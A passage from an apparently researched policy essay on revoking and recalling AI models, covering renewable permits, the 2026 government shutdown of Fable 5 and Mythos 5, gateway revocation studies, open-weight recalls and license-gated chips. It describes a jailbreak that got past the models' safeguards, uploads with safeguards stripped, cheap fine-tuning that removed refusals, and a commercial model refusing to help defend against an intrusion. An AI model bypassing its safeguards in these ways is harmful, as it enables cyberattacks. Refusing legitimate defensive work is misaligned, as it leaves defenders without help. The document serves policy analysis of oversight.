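Renewable permits also make suspension simple. The testing body can withhold permits while the company repairs Heron, then resume issuing them. Li and Feigenbaum opposed putting certificates on hold because an auditor would have to reconstruct every change in a certificate's status to know whether it was valid on a particular day. Dated permits avoid this problem because each one states the days it covers.

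A longer validity period lets Heron keep running through longer outages but can delay withdrawal. If a permit lasts *V* days and the testing body renews it every *R* days, Heron can keep running through an outage of at least *V* − *R* days, but withdrawal can take up to *V* days. With seven-day permits renewed daily, Heron would keep running through a six-day outage, but withdrawal could take a week. With one-day permits renewed hourly, withdrawal would take at most a day, but a 23-hour outage could stop Heron.

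The regulator could avoid relying on very short-lived permits by also sending gateways a revocation list twice a day. Most gateways would then learn of an emergency withdrawal within 12 hours, and the permit's expiry would stop any gateway that missed the list. On the web, shorter validity periods also keep revocation lists smaller, because a revoked certificate can be removed from the list once it expires. Schanck estimates that if certificates lasted at most 90 days, CRLite could stop sending its large periodic files and use only 107 kilobytes a day.

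### Leverage, outages and automatic renewals

The authority that issues permits could stop a model by letting its permit expire. It would not have to find a danger, give reasons or issue an order that a court could review, unless the law required it to. Officials would have the leverage that opponents of licensing fear, and could use it at every renewal rather than only at launch.

The law could require the authority to renew every permit unless it gives written reasons for refusing, and let a court order a temporary permit during an appeal. These rules would make the power harder to abuse, but the developer would still lose business if the authority ignored the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, prohibitions lapse unless officials renew them, so the burden of official inaction falls on the government instead. For most models, ordinary revocation with a pushed list would probably be enough.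 Renewable permits make more sense where a few extra days of use could cause many deaths, and where the developer has a strong reason to ignore an order.

Outages at the permit issuer could also halt models that work well. A seven-day permit would outlast most technical failures, since the status servers that Chung and colleagues monitored usually recovered within hours. But a budget dispute that sent the regulator's staff home for a month could stop every authorized model at about the same time. Renewals should therefore be automatic, and a second organization should be able to issue them in an emergency. However, a second issuer also gives thieves another signing key to steal and a developer someone else to pressure for a permit that the regulator has refused.

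Automatic renewal has its own weakness, because nobody examines the model each time. Let's Encrypt can issue certificates every few days because a computer can quickly check who controls a domain. Software could similarly check that Heron's weights still have the approved hash and that its developer has filed the required incident reports. But the software couldn't detect whether the model had started giving bad advice about a newly approved drug.

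A hospital might see a permit issued this morning and assume that someone tested Heron this morning. To prevent this, each permit should show the date of the last full test as well as the date of renewal. The tests could follow a separate schedule, with the first retest after a few months of use. Lee and colleagues found that recalls of AI medical devices often came within a year of authorization, so an annual test would come too late to catch many early faults.

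## Shutting down a hosted model: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Fable 5 had no permit that could lapse. The US Commerce Department stopped it in June 2026 by sending a letter to its developer, Anthropic, and the model was offline worldwide within five hours. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. The order took effect quickly because it depended almost entirely on one company complying. Its legal basis was doubtful, and officials did not disclose most of their evidence.

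### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. If so, the approval was informal and did not protect Anthropic three days later.

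*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

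According to Axios' source, an official phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving access without a license to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

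Taking effect was the shortest of the three stages of exposure. Amazon's warning reached the government two days after the launch, officials issued the order about a day later, and Anthropic carried it out the same evening.

The letter's wording did not match the danger officials described. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have obeyed the letter without fixing the jailbreak and kept Fable 5 available to every American. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls knowing they would have that result.

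### How the order spread

Customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps and through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced two more routes (AWS, 2026). One of them, Amazon Bedrock, keeps customers' data within AWS. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered the model, and products such as GitHub's coding assistant had built it in. The department sent its letter only to Anthropic, which then had to pass the instruction on.

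The programmer Willison (2026) wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute to find out when it would stop answering. Most of the other times come from copies of companies' status notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
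|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two Anthropic apps | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script gets its first refusal | 4 h 38 min |
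| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, a maker of workplace software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |

Only Willison's entries record actual use, while the other entries show when companies made announcements. Anthropic announced the suspension over an hour before Willison's access ended. The AWS notice doesn't show when Bedrock answered its last request. GitHub (2026) suspended the model across its Copilot products the same day but did not give a time.

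Anthropic could probably have turned off a model in less than four and a half hours. Axios reports that Anthropic executives were still arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming. Even so, the order took effect faster than most certificate revocations. A certificate authority may take up to 24 hours to revoke a certificate after learning of a stolen key, and the revocation then has to reach billions of browsers.

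Customers also had other models to switch to. GitHub kept Anthropic's other models running, and Notion switched its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A shutdown would have been harder to carry out if the customers' software had worked only with Fable 5.

The government had already seen a narrower kind of revocation work. A few weeks earlier, it had asked Anthropic to stop giving a foreign telecommunications company access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic did so without any threat of export controls, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic could cut off one organization because it kept a list of everyone allowed to use Mythos. But Fable 5 was a product for hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic didn't know which of them were foreign.

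### The "is informed" letter

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. Such letters take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department fairly regularly sends them to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it considers the breadth of this order unprecedented.

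According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send the models abroad, to move them between or within foreign countries, or to release them to a foreign person in the United States. It could apply through the Commerce Department's usual online portal, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed the order. The order would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, revised or rescinded it.

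The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review points out that the first provision concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including US allies. The letter also did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible, although Freifeld reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in it that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China or Russia. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which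 carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the second provision's statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed part of this at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Officials could therefore block the model with fewer approvals than they would have needed to license its use.

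Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI found in its tests that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but the department hasn't publicly explained how CAISI's findings supported the order.

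### Whether using a model is an export

The department can require an export license only for what the law treats as an export. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule would probably cover a foreign employee who handles Fable 5's weights, but an ordinary user only sends questions and gets answers.

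Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

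The government's best reply is that access to a model may amount to a transfer of the technology if users can copy the model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code.

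Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop certain restricted products, and a detailed answer about building a cyberattack tool might qualify. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. The company argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction.

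Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The suit ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export, so BIS can make the same claim against the next developer. Any suspension that lasts only a few weeks is likely to escape review, because customers have little reason to keep paying lawyers once they have the model back.

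### What the jailbreak allowed

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version on X. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

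Anthropic's sources deny that the company refused to fix anything. They say the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since an official with a short deadline could easily hear a request for evidence as a refusal.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

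Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

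This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique, or one found by the other five companies, would have elicited something only Fable 5 could do. Officials were concerned with the model's underlying ability. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level. On that view, even a minor jailbreak matters because it shows that the safeguards on an unusually capable model can be bypassed.

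But the government published no evidence that the hole led to those abilities. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, every developer of a sufficiently capable model would risk having it shut down.

### How the models came back

The talks reached an impasse within four days, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain organizations. The letter cited "significant progress", but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do (*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had judged it safe. The four members of Congress had asked to be told by 26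 June who would make that decision and by what criteria.

On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models. A license was "no longer required", according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick publicly attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The main known change was the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. The classifier did not change the model's underlying abilities, so if those were the real concern, it did not address it.

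The same day, Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. It did not describe these commitments as conditions.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

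- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on the last, because Anthropic had publicly described the method on the night of the shutdown. Officials would need a rule for combining the scores before they could use the scale to decide when to act. Even so, a published threshold of this kind would have given Anthropic and the government a definite standard to argue about on 12 June.

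Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Amazon's cloud that day, and Notion closed its incident at 6:08 p.m. Eastern time. The suspension had lasted about 19 days.

### Receiving an order and enforcing it

AWS's notice showed that it had received Anthropic's request. To know whether a revocation has worked, someone must also check that every route to the model has closed. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this gap in gateways, the programs that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool such as a file store or a database. They divide a revocation into six stages:

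1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked permission.
6. No forbidden action gets through during a stated period.

In the main experiment, two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the revocations looked successful to the issuer. The researchers sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. The connected gateways refused all 113 requests sent to them, but the 112 sent to the disconnected gateways succeeded. All 30 rounds gave the same result, as did a second run on separate machines.

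The researchers had fixed the 112 in advance by assigning that many requests to the disconnected gateways, so the figure says nothing about how often such failures happen in practice. What the experiment does show is that an issuer who looks only at the first four stages can't tell a complete revocation from one that has half failed. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore count a revocation *e* as complete over a period *W* only if

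complete(*e*, *W*) = recorded(*e*) and, for every gateway *g*: enforced(*g*, *e*) and no effect(*g*, *e*, *W*)

The last condition needs evidence from the tools themselves, such as the files or database entries a request would have changed, because a gateway could wrongly report a refusal. The rule also covers only the gateways on the issuer's list.

By this standard, there is little public evidence on Fable 5. Willison's script is evidence of the sixth stage for only one customer on one route. Outsiders could have run similar scripts on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and a regulator could have asked them to. Few people could have tested Mythos 5, because only selected organizations had access. No one outside Anthropic could check whether its foreign employees had stopped using the models, although the letter explicitly covered those employees.

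Outsiders also had trouble checking compliance because the department kept its order confidential. Until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, the public relied on Anthropic's description and reporters' accounts. Customers could see that Fable 5 had stopped working but could not tell whether the government had required the shutdown or what would allow the model to restart.

The 4 hours and 38 minutes before Willison's access ended included time for Anthropic to read the letter and decide how to comply, so a faster off switch would have saved only part of that time. Anthropic and the government could have saved more time by agreeing in advance on whom to call, what evidence to send and who could decide.

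### If the developer refuses or has no customers

Anthropic complied under threat of criminal penalties, while preparing to go public. A developer with less to lose might keep its model running. The department would then have to go to court or turn to the cloud companies. It could probably send each of them a separate letter, and they would have good reason to obey, since one model is a small part of their business. But Amazon also supplies computing power to Anthropic, and turning off those machines could stop other Claude models that the order did not cover.

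The June order would have been far less effective against a model used only inside the company. Export controls would have kept the model from foreign employees, but American staff could have kept using it. Rozenshtein warns that controls on the weights could even exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. To stop all internal use, the government would need a different power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, which explicitly covers internal use.

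Most of the evidence of compliance would also disappear. No cloud company would post a notice, and no customer could run a script to check whether the model still responded. Inspectors would need access to the developer's records of running jobs and a way to find computers missing from those records.

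## Recalling a model whose weights have been downloaded

A developer that runs its own model can switch it off, willingly or under a court order. Once the developer has published the weights, other people hold complete working copies on machines the developer does not control.

Revoking a model's authorization doesn't delete downloaded copies, just as revoking a website's certificate doesn't delete a private key that a thief has copied. But the thief can use the key and certificate only to convince browsers that a fake server is genuine, so they become useless once browsers refuse the certificate. A downloaded model doesn't depend on anyone else's acceptance, so it still runs on its owner's computer whatever its legal status, even without an internet connection.

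Other people's acceptance of a model still matters when the owner of a copy depends on them. A hospital that runs its own copy of Heron needs an insurer, and a company that builds an app on a model needs customers and a way to take payments. A recall can put pressure on both, but not on someone who uses a model alone and in private.

### Four ways to withdraw a published model

"Recalling" published weights could mean any of four measures.

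| Measure | Who can take it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new downloads | The developer, or a model hub (a website that distributes weights) | Every existing copy |
| Stop commercial hosting | Companies that offer the model as an online service | Copies on users' own or rented machines |
| Warn users | The developer, hub or regulator | Copies whose owners miss or ignore the warning |
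| Disable copies | Each owner, or a remote authority if the hardware allows it | Copies on hardware without remote control, if the owner refuses |

Warnings are hard to deliver because the publisher of a freely downloadable model, unlike a maker of medical devices, doesn't know who has it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the adoption of open models as inherently hard to measure. A public announcement may be the only option. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would publicize the risks of Chinese models in general.

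The developer may also have given up the legal right to object. Many developers publish weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits copying and redistribution and is irrevocable by its own terms. A government could still prohibit the model's use, but the developer could not withdraw its permission because it had changed its mind.

### What happened after models were removed

Microsoft tried to withdraw a language model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024. Company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 without completing the required toxicity test, which checks for offensive or harmful output. Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. On 16 April the team apologized in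 a post reproduced by Android Authority, explaining that it was unfamiliar with the new release process.

By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. Microsoft had acted about as fast as Anthropic did when it shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic's customers never had the weights.

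At least one commercial host, OctoAI, also kept offering WizardLM-2. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published later that week, the company invited developers to try the model and said it was listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI had disclosed the name and commissioned its own toxicity tests, but an inspector who searched its catalog for "WizardLM" could still have missed the model.

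Advance notice can make a removal less effective. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. People had used such models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders short notice of the removal, and users organized to copy the collection. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. A ban without notice would have given users less time to copy the models, but it would also have surprised people with legitimate projects.

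Hugging Face is now the most important place to stop new downloads. It holds about three million models, and more than 200,000 companies rely on it (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). Its policy prohibits models designed to break into computer systems or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out the safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks.

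Similar models stayed up, including some from the same uploader. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others. Its policy depends on what a model is designed for, so an uploader may be able to keep a model online by describing it differently.

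Removal from a large hub can still reduce harm. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished result to everyone is a different matter. A hub can also block exact copies by matching their hashes. Altered versions are harder to find, and popular models have many. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

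### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace the equipment.

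Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the warning as saying that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen say this about foreign technology that has become embedded, citing Huawei and ZTE. For AI models, they write that replacing the copies and derivatives "can take months of work". They consider finding the copies far harder than finding equipment, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

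Evidence from individual companies also suggests that replacing a model can take months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, said it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately.

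Those are the company's own estimates, and it had an interest in making its dependence look manageable. But they are plausible because changing a model mostly means changing software and testing the result, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending crews to radio towers. Removal across the whole economy could still take years, because many companies may not know which models they use. For example, Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

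The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from. They also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. These records would help recall any model, whatever its country of origin. A hospital can't act on a warning about a base model if it doesn't know that its software contains that model.

### The case for open weights

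Supporters of open weights accept that weights can't be withdrawn once published. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed it, including Google, Nvidia, Hugging Face and DoorDash.

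The signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face's own experience supports this. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that when intruders broke into the company's systems in July 2026, it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, in its defense after a commercial model had refused to help.

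The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and makes it harder for outsiders to see what goes wrong. The Fable 5 shutdown illustrates the first danger, since customers lost the model for 19 days because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running downloaded weights would have kept working, so the property that prevents justified recalls also protects users from unjustified ones.

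The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions do not make published models disappear, and that American researchers could no longer study them while everyone else continued to use them. This is a strong argument against banning research on models that are already public, but it is much weaker before a developer releases a model, when there may be no copies outside the company.

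The argument from defense is also compatible with delaying the release of weights. A developer could give security teams access to a hosted model for several months before publishing the weights, so that they could repair the flaws the model finds.

### Chips that need a license to run

To disable copies without their owners' cooperation, an authority would need some control over the hardware. One proposal is a chip that works only while it holds a fresh signed license:

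1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores the license issuer's public key inside it.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the issuer with its identity.
3. The issuer checks who owns the chip and whether that owner is complying with the rules. It then signs a license containing the chip's identity, the random number and an allowance of computing work.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old license or one meant for another chip.
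5. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it stops, or slows sharply, until it receives a new license.

A limit on work does not rely on a clock, which the owner could set back. However, how long an unlicensed chip keeps running then depends on how much the owner uses it. An allowance that covers *A* days at full speed lasts *A*/*u* days if the chip is busy for a fraction *u* of the time. A 30-day allowance would therefore last 300 days on a chip in use a tenth of the time.

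Withholding the license would stop altered and renamed copies as well as the original, because the chip would no longer run anything. But it would be a crude way to recall a single model. To stop Heron in one hospital, the issuer would first have to learn that the hospital was still running it, and would then shut down everything else on the same chips.

A more precise design would have the chip run only models with a valid permit. Chips would check permits as browsers check certificates, and an altered copy of a revoked model would fail because it had no permit of its own. But every student who fine-tuned a model would then need permission. The chip would also have to distinguish AI models from other programs, which is difficult because AI consists largely of the same matrix arithmetic that scientists use for weather forecasts and physics. A skilled user could probably disguise a model as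 scientific computing.

Neither design would affect existing chips unless their owners installed new firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. If every new AI chip needed a license from January 2028 and owners replaced a fifth of their old chips each year, 60% of the old chips would still be running without a license in January 2030. The system would probably not cover laptops and gaming computers, which can run smaller models.

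Chip licenses would share the security weaknesses of renewable permits, but with wider effects. A thief with the issuer's signing key could license any chip, and a long outage at the issuer could stop chips in banks and hospitals. Owners could also tamper with the license check. Owners would also lose privacy, because the issuer would learn roughly how much each chip was working and, under the stricter design, which models it ran.

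The objection about power is harder to answer with better engineering. Whoever controlled the licenses could switch off a company's or a country's computers for reasons unrelated to safety. The chipmaker would be an obvious choice to run the system, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all, but after the purchase it could control new downloads as well as the hardware on which people run existing copies.

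Requiring signatures from any two of three independent organizations would prevent any one of them from licensing a chip or shutting it down alone. The arrangement would also still work if someone stole one key, but it would not protect anyone if a government could give orders to two of the organizations.

### Where chip legislation stands in December 2026

Congress is considering a much more limited measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China by checking where exported chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose among options such as periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. These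 methods would help officials find a diverted chip but would not switch it off, and the requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that they could do the tracking, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Even if Foster is right, reporting a location is simpler than checking a license before every large computation.

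The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Senate had still not acted a few days later, when Senator Jim Banks urged it to pass export controls without delay (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

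### A company, a cloud host and a determined individual

Nobody can recall the files of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, but whether anyone can stop their use depends on who has them.

A large company would usually obey a recall order, because it has lawyers, auditors and employees who might report it, and one model is rarely worth a large fine. But DoorDash's estimate suggests that the company would struggle to comply quickly. If a regulator ordered it to stop using an embedded model, the company might need six months to prepare a tested replacement. Until then, it could either break the order or switch off whatever depended on the model. A six-month deadline might be acceptable for a model that occasionally writes insecure code, but not for one that approves fatal doses.

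A cloud host can act much faster if it offers the model as a service. It knows which weights it has loaded, whatever name it sells them under, and can remove them within hours. It knows far less about what customers run when they rent bare machines and load their own files. To stop those customers from running the recalled model, the host would have to respond to reports about particular accounts or inspect customers' work, which many pay it not to do. Some customers would move to a host in a country that did not recognize the order.

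A determined individual with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can ignore the recall. Pirate Face, a file-sharing site, advertises copies of open models that nobody can take down. Large models are harder to run because they need more memory. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama takes up 810 gigabytes, which would need eleven data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 203 gigabytes and could fit on three chips, which an individual could rent by the hour without telling the host what they were for.

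A recall is therefore worth attempting when harm comes mainly from ordinary use. If Heron gives bad advice, most of the patients at risk are in hospitals that want to stop using it, so a recall that reaches 95% of the copies might prevent nearly all the harm. But if a model could help one person build a weapon, the same recall would achieve very little, because the people most likely to misuse the model would keep their copies.

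### What to decide before releasing the weights

Whoever authorizes the release, whether the developer or someone else, has to decide before publication whether the model would be acceptable without its safeguards, and refuse the release if it would be too dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut refusals by Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Tests run with the safeguards working are therefore a poor guide to the version some users will soon have.

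It also makes sense to offer the model only as a hosted service at first, because many faults appear in early use, when the developer can still withdraw it. Competition limits the benefit of delaying the release of the weights. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's model could build cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Even so, a delay of a few months may be enough for defenders to repair the most serious flaws.

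The release of WizardLM-2 shows that an approval requirement needs a mechanism to enforce it. Microsoft's policy was clear, but the researchers could publish the files without the board's consent. A company could give the board control of the only account or signing key that can publish weights, so that a forgotten test would delay the release.

If the developer wants to be able to warn users, it has to collect their contact details when they download the model, because it can't reconstruct the list later. Registration won't identify people who get copies from someone else, but it would let the developer reach many of the companies and hospitals most likely to respond.

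The developer and its own government decide whether to release a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights and evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. American officials had no say in those releases, but American companies still choose whether to adopt the models. The House committees asked DoorDash for its plans to replace them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. A company that tests a replacement before it adopts a model could obey a recall in days rather than months.

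## When revocation is delayed or resisted

A company that needs six months to replace a model will ask the regulator for more time. Someone then has to decide whether to revoke anyway, knowing that this will hurt customers, who may fight the decision. Certificate authorities have faced this choice for years under fixed deadlines, which they have often missed. In *MRSP 3.0*, Wilson (2024) opened a public debate on delayed revocation for Mozilla's root program. Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Sectigo counted 30 reports of delayed revocation from 20 authorities in 2024 and recalled that most of the delays were deliberate.

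### The 24-hour and five-day deadlines

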